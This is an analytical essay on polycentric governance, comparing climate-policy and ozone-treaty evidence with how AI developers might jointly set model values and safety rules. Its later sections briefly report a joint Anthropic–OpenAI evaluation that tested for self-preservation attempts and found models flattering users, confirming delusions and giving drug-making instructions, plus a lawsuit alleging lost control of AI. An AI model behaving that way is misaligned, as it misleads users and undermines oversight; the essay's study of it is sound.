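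Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and recommended monitoring whether the institutions were organising themselves or were inadequate. Their advice is sensible, though it rests on analogies with other fields. They were also considering international AI policy in general, and the case for a central body may be weaker for values than for, say, technical safety standards. Countries could agree on how to test whether a model helps people make weapons and still disagree about how it should discuss religion.

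*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) takes a compatible view. It argues that competition between states and the weaknesses of existing international bodies make a strong new central institution unlikely, and that strengthening and coordinating the existing bodies is more realistic. This is mainly an argument about feasibility, and it would not reassure anyone who thinks those bodies are too weak to be worth coordinating.

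### Can the theory still fail?

Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, systematically reviewed the published studies. McGinnis was a co-author, so the assessment comes from within the Ostrom school. They found that polycentric governance is no panacea, since studies have associated it with both good and bad outcomes. Researchers have also largely failed to study how these systems change over time, which makes it hard to say why they work in some settings and not in others. To fill this gap, they propose tracing how a system's context, day-to-day operation and results affect one another.

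Mixed results are compatible with the claim that many centres do better under certain conditions. They disprove the claim that many centres always do better, but Ostrom did not make that claim. The conditional claim becomes too easy to defend, because after each failure a supporter can find some condition that was missing, such as enforcement in the eurozone or an effective city council in Flint, and keep the theory unchanged. A supporter of central authority can do the same by saying that the central body was badly designed.

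Someone who proposes that many bodies should share authority over the values of AI models could avoid this problem by stating in advance who would detect a breach, who could enforce a penalty, which decisions each body could block, and what outcome would count as failure. If the arrangement met these conditions and still did worse than a centralised one, that would be evidence against it.

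## Has polycentric governance worked for climate change?

Climate policy is the largest real test of whether many centres of authority can manage a global problem. No single body governs the atmosphere. Countries sign treaties, but they also set their own targets, as do American states, cities and companies. These actors copy each other's policies and sometimes undo each other's work. Supporters of polycentric governance explained years ago why this arrangement should help, and we can now compare their predictions with some results.

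### Ostrom's case against waiting for a treaty

By 2009 more than 180 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, but the United States had not. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, a background paper for the World Bank, Ostrom (2009) argued that it was unreasonable to wait for effective global policies. She made the case again in a 2010 article in *Global Environmental Change*.

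One of her main reasons was that cutting emissions often brings local benefits as well as global ones. Suppose a city spends $10 million on insulating homes, which prevents $30 million of climate damage worldwide. If a thousandth of that damage would have fallen on the city, its share of the benefit is $30,000, and a city that cared only about itself would not spend the money. But if residents also save $8 million on heating and $4 million on health care because the air is cleaner, the city gains $2 million more than it spends, even without counting the climate benefit.

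Local benefits motivate a city to cut emissions only up to a point. Once the city has made every cut that pays for itself, the next $10 million it spends might bring only $3 million in local benefits, and it is again tempted to free ride. Local benefits can therefore explain why climate action starts without a treaty, but not why it would go far enough.

Ostrom's other reasons were trust and learning. People comply with costly rules when they believe others are complying too, which is hard to believe of strangers on the other side of the world if the only policy is global. Governments that try different policies can also find out which ones work.

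Ostrom thought global policies could go badly wrong. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, rich countries could pay for emission cuts in poorer ones and count the cuts as their own. Chemical manufacturers earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and according to researchers she cites, some produced the gas just to destroy it. The credits brought in more than €4.7 billion for cuts that would have cost about €100 million. A city could also create a subsidy that people exploit. Ostrom accepted that every scale had seen both good policies and disasters, and she did not deny the need for global policies.

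Ostrom also acknowledged problems with acting at smaller scales. The most serious is leakage, in which emissions move elsewhere instead of disappearing. Suppose a climate policy causes a European chemical plant to lose customers to an overseas competitor. If the European plant emits 100 tonnes less and the competitor emits 70 tonnes more, global emissions fall by only 30 tonnes. If the competitor's plant is dirtier and emits 120 tonnes more, global emissions rise by 20 tonnes. Ostrom also listed free riding, inconsistent policies that make it harder to sell new technology, and poor certification. In a study of 93 projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, most of the consultants who were supposed to check the claimed cuts lacked the necessary knowledge.

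Elinor Ostrom's examples of success were mostly plans or early claims. In Berkeley, California, property owners could have the city pay for solar panels, then repay it through their property taxes over 20 years. They applied for all $1.5 million of the pilot money within ten minutes. That shows people wanted the panels, but not how much carbon the panels saved. She reported that the European Union members that had signed Kyoto emitted 2% less carbon dioxide in 2005 than in 1990, but the EU's emissions trading scheme began only in 2005, so it can't explain much of that fall. Her figure for the fall in London's emissions after the city began charging drivers came from Wikipedia.

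One experiment that Ostrom described elsewhere gives better evidence. A utility in Sacramento sent 35,000 randomly chosen customers a report comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Over six months, these customers cut their use by 2% more than customers who got an ordinary statement, which is a real but small effect of a local policy.

### Copying and trust

In *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, Cole (2015) wrote that nobody had yet given sufficient reasons to believe that a polycentric approach would produce better climate outcomes. He tried to supply them by developing Ostrom's points about learning and trust.

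His main example of learning is London's congestion charge, which began in 2003. Other large cities watched it closely, and Stockholm and Milan introduced their own charges. New York's mayor proposed one in 2007, but the state legislature blocked it, and the city did not start charging drivers until January 2025. So cities copy each other, though slowly, and a higher authority can stop them. The charges were mainly meant to reduce traffic and pay for public transport. This fits Ostrom's point about local benefits, but it doesn't show that cities will copy a policy whose only benefit is to the climate.

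Cole's example of trust-building is a working group that the United States and China set up in April 2013. Officials met regularly and out of public view. In November 2014 the two presidents announced a deal. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak by 2030. Cole saw this as an implicit endorsement of the polycentric approach.

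The deal probably did help the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement in 2015. But it was an agreement between two national governments that wanted a new global treaty, so it is weak evidence about cities or companies. Cole also warned that an American election could reverse the policy, and this happened. Trust between officials did not bind the next president, and the United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice. Its emissions were only about a fifth below their 2005 level in 2024 and rose in 2025, so it missed the target. Cole acknowledges that existing research shows little about how the scale of communication affects cooperation, especially in international negotiations.

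*Governing Climate Change* (2018), edited by Andrew Jordan, Dave Huitema, Harro van Asselt and Johanna Forster, turned the theory into five propositions that researchers could check: action starts locally, the different bodies adjust to each other, they experiment, trust builds up more easily, and local initiatives work best under some overarching rules. The contributors documented much activity but had much less to report on how far it had reduced emissions. A later article, *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, extends Ostrom's list of advantages to at least six, but these are also reasons to expect success rather than measurements of it.

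### A model in which local institutions do better

Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, used a mathematical model to compare one global institution with many local ones. In the model, 100 players, who could represent countries, interact in groups of four. Suppose each player starts with 100 points and can contribute 10 towards preventing a disaster. Unless at least three of the four contribute, everyone in the group risks losing all their remaining points.

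Some contributors, whom Vasconcelos and colleagues call punishers, give up another 3 points to support an institution that fines non-contributors 30 points each. A global institution needs 25 punishers among the 100 players and fines non-contributors in every group. A local institution needs only one punisher in a group of four, but it can fine only members of that group. Players tend to copy others who are doing better and occasionally change strategy at random.

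| Chance of disaster if a group fails | Groups that succeed, global institution | Groups that succeed, local institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

When the risk is high, fear of the disaster is enough to make most players contribute, so the type of institution hardly matters. When the risk is low, a global institution does not last. Once fines have made everybody contribute, punishers still give up 3 points to support an institution that has nobody left to fine. This leaves them slightly worse off than ordinary contributors, so players stop being punishers. When fewer than 25 remain, the fines stop and free riders return.

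Local institutions can survive with fewer supporters. A global institution needs 25 punishers among the 100 players, so it can't operate with 20. With that number, though, about 60% of randomly chosen groups of four will contain at least one punisher and can fine their free riders. With 30 punishers, the global institution does better because it covers every group, while local ones cover about 77%. Local institutions do better in the model because players rarely sustain 25 punishers when the risk is low.

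The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that one willing member can pay for enforcement in a group. A single country cannot usually fine three others. A more serious problem is that each group in the model has its own target and its own disaster. If 57% of the groups succeed, the model counts those groups as safe. But countries share one atmosphere, so a group that keeps its promises still suffers from the emissions of those that don't. If preventing dangerous warming required three-quarters of all players to contribute, and only members of the successful groups did, everyone would fail.

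Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that neither kind of institution was robust to free riding, and that the mechanism works best in small groups. Their model gives a good reason to start enforcement in small coalitions, which can begin before most of the world agrees. It doesn't show that the coalitions would together stabilize the climate. Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2015) again found many institutions more efficient than one, but the same team used a similar kind of model, so the result is not much of an independent check.

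### Experiments with a shared disaster

Later models of this kind drew on an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008). They put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everybody kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they all risked losing it.

If every student paid an equal share of the target, €20, each would keep €20. If nobody paid anything, each would keep on average €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50%, and €36 at 10%. So only the 90% risk gave the group a strong reason to pay. Five of ten groups reached the target at that risk, one of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

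The failures at 10% were sensible, at least for people who cared only about money. The failures at 90% are more worrying. Groups of six still missed the target half the time, even though members knew what it was, could see what the others had paid and would almost certainly lose their remaining money if they fell short.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested whether people cooperate to prevent a shared loss when they don't know exactly how much they must contribute to avoid it. Groups of ten could contribute up to 200 tokens between them, after announcing a group target and individual pledges. In one version, each player lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 tokens. Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, even if they didn't know how large the loss would be. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

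Uncertainty about the threshold weakens a player's incentive to contribute. If a group has contributed exactly 150 tokens and knows that it needs all of them, a player who takes one back causes everyone, including himself, to lose €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, taking back one token raises the chance of that loss by only about one percentage point. This costs the player 15 cents on average, and half of the tokens were worth €1 each. He therefore gains by taking back a €1 token, even though the group would want him to leave it in because the expected loss to all ten players is €1.50.

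Players who did not know the threshold tended to pledge less than they proposed and give less than they pledged. Countries do something similar when they agree on a temperature limit and then promise too little to meet it. Neither experiment compared one institution with many, so they aren't evidence that either arrangement is better. But they suggest that a polycentric system will struggle if its members can't tell how much restraint is enough. In the model by Vasconcelos and colleagues, every group has a fixed threshold.

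### Measured results of pledges

Katharina and Axel Michaelowa (2017) examined 109 transnational climate initiatives, in which cities, companies, governments or other organisations cooperate across borders. They checked whether each initiative had a target for cutting emissions, incentives to meet it, a baseline for measuring cuts, and a procedure for monitoring and verifying them. About half had none of the four, and fewer than 15% had at least three. An initiative without a target may still spread useful knowledge, but nobody can tell how much it reduces emissions.

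Cities that made specific promises have done better. Angel Hsu and colleagues (2020) studied more than 1,000 European cities that had joined the Covenant of Mayors, a network whose members pledge to cut emissions, and found about 60% on track to meet their 2020 targets. But this is limited evidence that the cities' own efforts worked, because if the national power company replaces a coal plant with wind farms, every city it supplies gets closer to its target.

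The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a group of north-eastern American states, caps the carbon dioxide that power plants may emit and makes the plants buy permits. Brian Murray and Peter Maniloff (2015) estimated that emissions in the region would have been 24% higher without the scheme, after accounting for the recession and cheap natural gas. But Harrison Fell and Maniloff (2018) found that power plants in neighbouring states had increased their output, offsetting part of the reduction through the leakage that Ostrom described.

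Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020) estimated that the EU's trading scheme cut carbon dioxide emissions by more than a billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total emissions. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes around the world and found that at least 17 had reduced emissions, by between 5% and 21%.

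These are the most convincing results, and they come from laws with penalties. The schemes are polycentric globally, because governments introduced them separately, without a worldwide authority. But each scheme has an authority that can fine power plants within its own territory. Their success is therefore better evidence for separate governments acting without a global treaty than for voluntary promises.

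Companies have a mixed record of keeping their climate promises. Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emission targets ended in 2020. They found that 88 had missed their targets and another 320 had stopped reporting on them, so about 39% either failed or left no evidence of success. Almost none of the failures attracted press attention, and reputation can't discipline a company if nobody notices that it broke its promise.

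Even a company that reports success may not have cut its emissions much. Anders Bjørn and colleagues (2022) studied 115 companies with targets based on climate science. By the companies' own figures, their emissions from purchased energy fell by about 31% between 2015 and 2019. But many had bought certificates that let them count their electricity as renewable, and these purchases often didn't lead to new wind or solar farms. When the certificates were excluded, emissions fell by only about 10%.

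Adding up everybody's cuts can also exaggerate the total, because a company, its city and its country may all count the same saving. Under a fixed cap, some savings don't reduce total emissions. If a cap lets power plants emit 100 million tonnes and a city saves electricity that would have produced 5 million tonnes, the plants that supply the city need fewer permits. They can sell the spare ones to other plants, which may then emit 5 million tonnes more. Officials can prevent this by cancelling permits, but only if they have authority over the cap.

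### What global emissions can't tell us

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its latest *Emissions Gap Report* in October 2026. The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). That was slightly less than in 2024, but the figures are too uncertain to show whether emissions are falling. To follow the report's lowest path back to 1.5°C of warming, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% by 2035. Current pledges, if kept, would cut them by 11–15%.

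The same article gives figures that could support the conclusion that polycentric governance has worked. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016, after governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Under that agreement each country chooses its own target, so it is considerably more polycentric than Kyoto. If emissions had kept growing at the old rate for the nine years to 2025, they would now be about 8% higher, at around 63 billion tonnes.

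Emissions alone don't show whether climate policies are working, because they also depend on economic growth, population, technology and the weather. Emissions can rise while policies are working, if they would otherwise have risen faster, and a recession can lower them when policies are achieving nothing. A single year's total can also be misleading. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's account of 2025, in which emissions from fossil fuels kept rising but lower emissions from land use offset the increase, partly because wildfires released less than in 2024.

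Changes in accounting can also look like changes in policy. The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies would achieve appeared to narrow in the 2026 report, largely because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge after the United States left the Paris Agreement, as Mail & Guardian explains. The previous year's edition, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), projected less warming than the one before it, but 0.1°C of the improvement came from new methods.

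Knowing exactly how much climate policies have cut emissions would not settle whether many centres are better than one, because that also depends on what the alternative would have achieved. Suppose the world now emits 58 units, the only figure in this example that people could observe, and would have emitted 66 without any climate policy. Polycentric governance then looks like a modest success. If an effective world authority could have brought emissions down to 45, polycentric governance looks like a poor substitute. But if the realistic alternative was another decade of arguing about a treaty, which would have left emissions at 64, it looks like the better choice.

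The best evidence therefore comes from studies that estimate what would have happened without a particular policy, such as those on carbon pricing. The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) reports UNEP's finding that climate policies have cut emissions in many places, while renewable energy has boomed. Solar power is probably the best example of learning across many centres. Germany's subsidies created a large market for panels, Chinese manufacturers made them much cheaper, and countries that had paid for neither effort could then buy them.

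The weakness of the arrangement is clearest in the United States, where emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than in any other country, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. Other countries kept cutting emissions after the United States withdrew, which is an advantage of having many centres, but they could not make the world's second-largest emitter return.

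### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. It set binding limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments later tightened the limits and added other chemicals. Every country has joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

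Part of the explanation is that members agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and a country that stays out saves 3 but loses 0.5 in trade for every country that has joined. With four members, a country that stays out loses only 2 in trade, so it still comes out ahead. With eight members it loses 4, so the last two countries want to join as well. The treaty could take effect only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, which helped membership pass the point where joining became attractive. A fund paid poorer countries for the extra expense of switching to other chemicals.

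The ozone problem was also much easier to solve than climate change. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Substitutes were available or within reach, and the companies that developed them could profit from a ban. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy, and many countries depended on the income from them.

The expected benefits of controlling CFCs also far exceeded the costs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports an American government estimate that controls would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits to Americans would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part, and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. Because even acting alone would bring benefits some 65 times the cost, the country had no reason to free ride.

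Trade measures would be harder to use for climate change because almost every product takes energy to make. The EU has begun to apply a carbon charge to some imports, including steel and cement, but this is a much weaker measure than refusing to trade with countries that stay out.

The treaty shows that a central agreement can work when it gives countries a reason to join and stay, but not that one centre could have managed everything. National governments enforced the limits, companies invented the substitutes, and independent scientists caught a serious violation. In 2018 the scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. This arrangement looks a lot like the overarching rules that Jordan and his co-editors included in their propositions.

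### Total effort and the weakest link

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett classifies global problems by how individual efforts combine. Climate change is mostly a total-effort problem, in which the result depends on the sum of what everyone does. If ten countries emit equal amounts and nine of them halve their emissions, the total falls by 45%. The tenth country free-rides, but the other nine still achieve 90% of the reduction that all ten could have made together.

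In a weakest-link problem, the result depends on whoever does least. Smallpox could have spread from any country where it survived back to countries that were free of it, so health workers had to eliminate it everywhere. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

A harmful request to an AI model can have this second structure. If nine of ten developers train their models to refuse it, a user can still go to the tenth. How much harm the nine prevent depends on how many users keep looking after a refusal. Suppose 100 people want help with something harmful, and each starts with a developer chosen at random. If they all give up after one refusal, about 10 get help, so the nine developers have prevented 90% of the harm. If half of them keep looking, about 55 get help. If all of them keep looking, all 100 get help and the nine have prevented nothing.

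The difference matters most when a single success would be a disaster. Someone who is refused a cruel joke about a colleague may not bother to try a second developer, but someone who wants to build a biological weapon has every reason to try all ten and needs only one to help.

Eradicating smallpox was easier than setting AI values in one important respect, because no country gained by keeping the disease. An AI developer that refuses fewer requests than its competitors may attract the customers they turn away. If so, setting AI values combines the weakest-link problem of smallpox with the temptation to free ride found in climate change, and it could be harder than either.

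### Which AI questions resemble climate change?

Choices about a model's values do not all have the same structure. Barrett also describes single-best-effort problems, such as deflecting an asteroid, where everyone benefits if one country succeeds. Some choices about values may hardly affect outsiders.

| Structure | Example outside AI | AI value question |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Carbon emissions | Whether models flatter or mislead ordinary users |
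| Weakest link | Smallpox | Whether a determined person can get help with a weapon |
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Whether anyone finds a reliable way to make a model follow its written rules |
| Little effect on outsiders | A town's holidays | How formally a local service addresses its users |

The climate record is most useful for total-effort questions. If a developer with 30% of the world's users makes its model more honest, those users benefit even without a treaty or similar changes by other developers. The developer may also gain customers who value honesty, which resembles the local benefits that Ostrom described. Climate experience suggests that such efforts can have a measurable effect, but that binding rules with independent checks work better than pledges. It also suggests a risk of leakage. If some users prefer flattery and leave for a competitor that offers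 it, the overall gain will be smaller than the developer's own figures show.

For weakest-link questions, the partial successes of climate policy are almost irrelevant. A carbon price that cuts a region's emissions by 10% helps, but a rule that keeps nine AI models from explaining how to make a pathogen may not help if a tenth still will. The ozone treaty is a better guide, because its members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. But governments could stop CFCs at a border, and a trade ban would achieve little against an open-weight model that people had already copied.

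Both kinds of question may also involve uncertain thresholds. Developers disagree about how capable a model has to be before its help with weapons becomes dangerous. If each thinks that one more small step probably won't matter, they are much like Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who couldn't tell which token would be decisive. A test that reliably showed where the danger begins might improve cooperation more than another round of pledges would.

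Having many centres works well for single-best-effort problems, where one success is enough for everyone, provided that the successful developer shares what it found. Ten teams trying different training methods are more likely to find a good one than ten teams all trying the same one, and the others can then copy it, as Stockholm copied London. Where a choice has little effect on outsiders, each community can decide for itself because there is no global problem to solve.

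A developer's behaviour rules may cover weapons, honesty and forms of address within a few pages, but there is no reason for the same body to decide them all. Agreement among all developers matters most for the rules on weapons. A developer can usefully adopt stricter rules on honesty even if no others do, and it can leave forms of address to whoever runs the local service.

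## Are AI developers a small group that deals with each other repeatedly?

Rules on weapons need the agreement of every developer, which would be easier to reach and keep if the developers resembled the fishers of Alanya. Like the fishers, they are few and know each other. But the fishers who drew lots in September had to fish at the spots they drew, whereas a handful of AI companies write behaviour rules that a much larger group lives with. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, by OpenAI's count.

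Fishers who give themselves a bad rule soon notice and have a strong reason to change it, but a developer can write a rule that works badly for users and lose nothing as long as the users stay. Good cooperation among developers would therefore be weak evidence of how users fare. For each group, we have to ask separately whether it has a clear boundary, whether its members expect to keep dealing with each other, and whether they can see violations.

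### A few companies that know each other

The number of developers depends on which companies one counts. In early 2025 Anthropic welcomed safety commitments from more than 16 frontier AI companies. Sixteen companies make 120 pairs, which a few people at each company could keep track of. The leading group is smaller. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate that group and the others will struggle to catch up.

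These companies also deal with each other constantly. Anthropic sells its models through the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*), so Google is both its competitor and its distributor. The companies also compete for recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes his strategy, which relies on this rivalry, as a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

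Amodei gives an example from hiring in a second essay, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, reputation can spread good conduct among developers without any agreement. But thezvi points out that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A practice that attracts engineers may also do little for the people who use the models.

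The best example of developers monitoring each other is from summer 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that each company used its own in-house tests. Anthropic tested for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, among other things. The companies turned off some of the safeguards outside the models so that testers could see what the models themselves would do. They published their findings on the same day. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first joint evaluation of its kind.

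Anthropic and OpenAI each let the other look for faults in its models and publish what it found. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, meaning that none had aims badly at odds with what its developer intended. But three of OpenAI's models were more willing than its o3 model to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic's models were more cautious but often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Because flattery is a matter of values, these tests are more relevant here than most safety work.

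However, the testers needed the other company's permission for some of their access, and Anthropic reportedly revoked that access soon afterwards, following a dispute over terms of use. At Alanya, no fisher could stop the others from seeing where his boat was. The companies had also not agreed in advance on what result would count as a violation, and a bad result carried no penalty beyond embarrassment.

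### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was opening its safety practices to outside evaluators. They would work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. They could check whether a company "is actually following" the practices it claims to follow, according to Amodei's essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

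Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a great idea the same day and wrote that "we will do the same". The heads of xAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. Ostrom's conditional cooperators are expected to behave this way once someone else has cooperated first.

OpenAI followed, but did less than Altman had promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people there for four months. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study one large training run, a narrower project than the survey it had proposed. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the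 four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which was the main job Amodei had in mind.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called this a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have a grievance, but the terms do give much less access than an employee has. Still, Apollo may publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable, which is more than outsiders had before. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiment also tended to give less than they had pledged.

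It is also doubtful that OpenAI was mainly responding to Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to an accord it had signed at the White House, and thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. California had just sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its AI. OpenAI may well have acted because of government pressure. Such pressure does not make the agreements worthless, since the groundwater users around Los Angeles also negotiated under pressure from a lawsuit, but it makes the agreements weaker evidence that developers can discipline each other.

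Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, questions that independence and reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. In Valencia, farmers also paid the guards who watched them, but the farmers along a canal employed the guards jointly, so a single farmer could not easily get rid of one who had caught him stealing. A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator can replace it for being too thorough. No single company could do so if all the developers paid into a common fund that assigned the evaluators.

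### Promises that one company can change

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy for handling dangerous models. In an earlier version, the company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the new version, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic could reasonably say that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful one takes its place. The change is still revealing, because the original pledge did not depend on what other companies did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, describes a later pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same. A single rival's refusal would cancel such a pledge.

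Companies also deliberately left room to revise early promises of this kind. Karnofsky (2024) observed in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that the companies' commitments were often fairly vague and marked as early or exploratory. He thought this was sensible in a field that changes quickly, because a company can try a rough rule, find its faults and improve it. The fishers of Alanya also took more than ten years to get their rota right, but they revised it together, and each was bound by it until the next revision. Competitors have little reason to rely on a developer's promise if the developer can rewrite it whenever keeping it becomes expensive.

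The White House accord has a related weakness because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026, committing to independent assessments of their safety controls. A signatory that ignores it risks its reputation and perhaps the government's goodwill, which may be enough to make companies comply while the public is paying attention.

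On 30 November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, which looks like a bigger sacrifice. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

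Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. The objection is strong for now, but an embedded evaluator could check both the dates and the exemptions. METR has already reviewed some of Anthropic's internal data and estimated from it that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. So developers can show outsiders information that competitors would otherwise have to guess, even when it doesn't make the developers look restrained.

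It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day. After Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) had remarked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader may lose less by slowing down than its rivals would, especially if they slow down too.

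Developers may also not hear about their rivals' incidents, and they cannot respond to violations they don't know about. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report one incident in May 2026 and has not said whether it told the European Union's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. This may be partly because the law is unclear about what companies must report.

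UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks only a law, not promises, can secure wide compliance. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) details his proposals, which include a mandatory wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one. Anthropic accepts a 14-day wait when it acts alone. Amodei presents the shorter wait as a first experiment, but one would also expect this gap from a company willing to hold back much further if its competitors had to do the same.

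### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Competition law may stop developers from making stronger agreements among themselves, since it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. One of Ostrom's principles is that outside governments let the users of a resource make their own rules, but AI developers may not have that freedom.

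Such laws exist for a good reason. A cartel is a small group whose members deal with each other repeatedly, watch each other and punish those who break their agreement. It can satisfy most of Ostrom's principles and still cheat everybody else, as the herdsmen cheated the farmers downstream. The American Conservative makes this charge against Amodei's proposals, arguing that heavy regulation would protect established companies from new ones.

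The charge is plausible for some proposals, such as a long list of mandatory tests, which a company with billions of dollars can meet more easily than a start-up can. It is less convincing for a rule that delays only the most capable models, because few new companies are training those. But the more closely developers resemble a village that manages its commons well, the more it matters whether anyone outside the group can overrule them.

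### What safety promises can show about values

Nearly all these promises concern safety. They are some evidence of whether developers keep their word and let others check, which would also matter for an agreement on values, but they aren't evidence that developers could reach such an agreement. Developers share an interest in preventing an AI disaster because they would all suffer if one led governments to shut the industry down. They have no such reason to give their AIs the same values, and may even attract customers by giving them different ones.

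In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman responded by complaining that Anthropic wanted to control what people do with AI and "write the rules themselves". The two companies had tested each other's models the previous summer. They could cooperate on finding faults while disagreeing about how much freedom users should have.

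An evaluator can also confirm that a model follows its developer's rules without asking whether the rules are good or who should have written them. This is a narrower check than the public might suppose, and even perfect compliance does not help people who object to the rules.

Values should be easier to police than safety in one respect, because a competitor cannot see when a training run begins but can compare a released model's answers with the published behaviour rules. Suppose a developer says its model flatters users in 5% of replies. A competitor that sends 1,000 test questions should get about 50 flattering replies, and rarely more than 65. If the true rate has risen to 10%, it will get about 100. A change of that size would be hard to hide, as long as both companies agree on what counts as flattery.

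Developers could therefore detect many breaches of an agreement about values, if they had one. The mutual tests came close to a trial of this. But developers did not, in any of these episodes, make a common rule about their models' values and penalise a member for breaking it. An example of that kind would extend Ostrom's claim about self-governance to AI.

### The belief that someone can win

People hold back now partly so that others will hold back later. That reason is much weaker if they expect one company or country to pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter.

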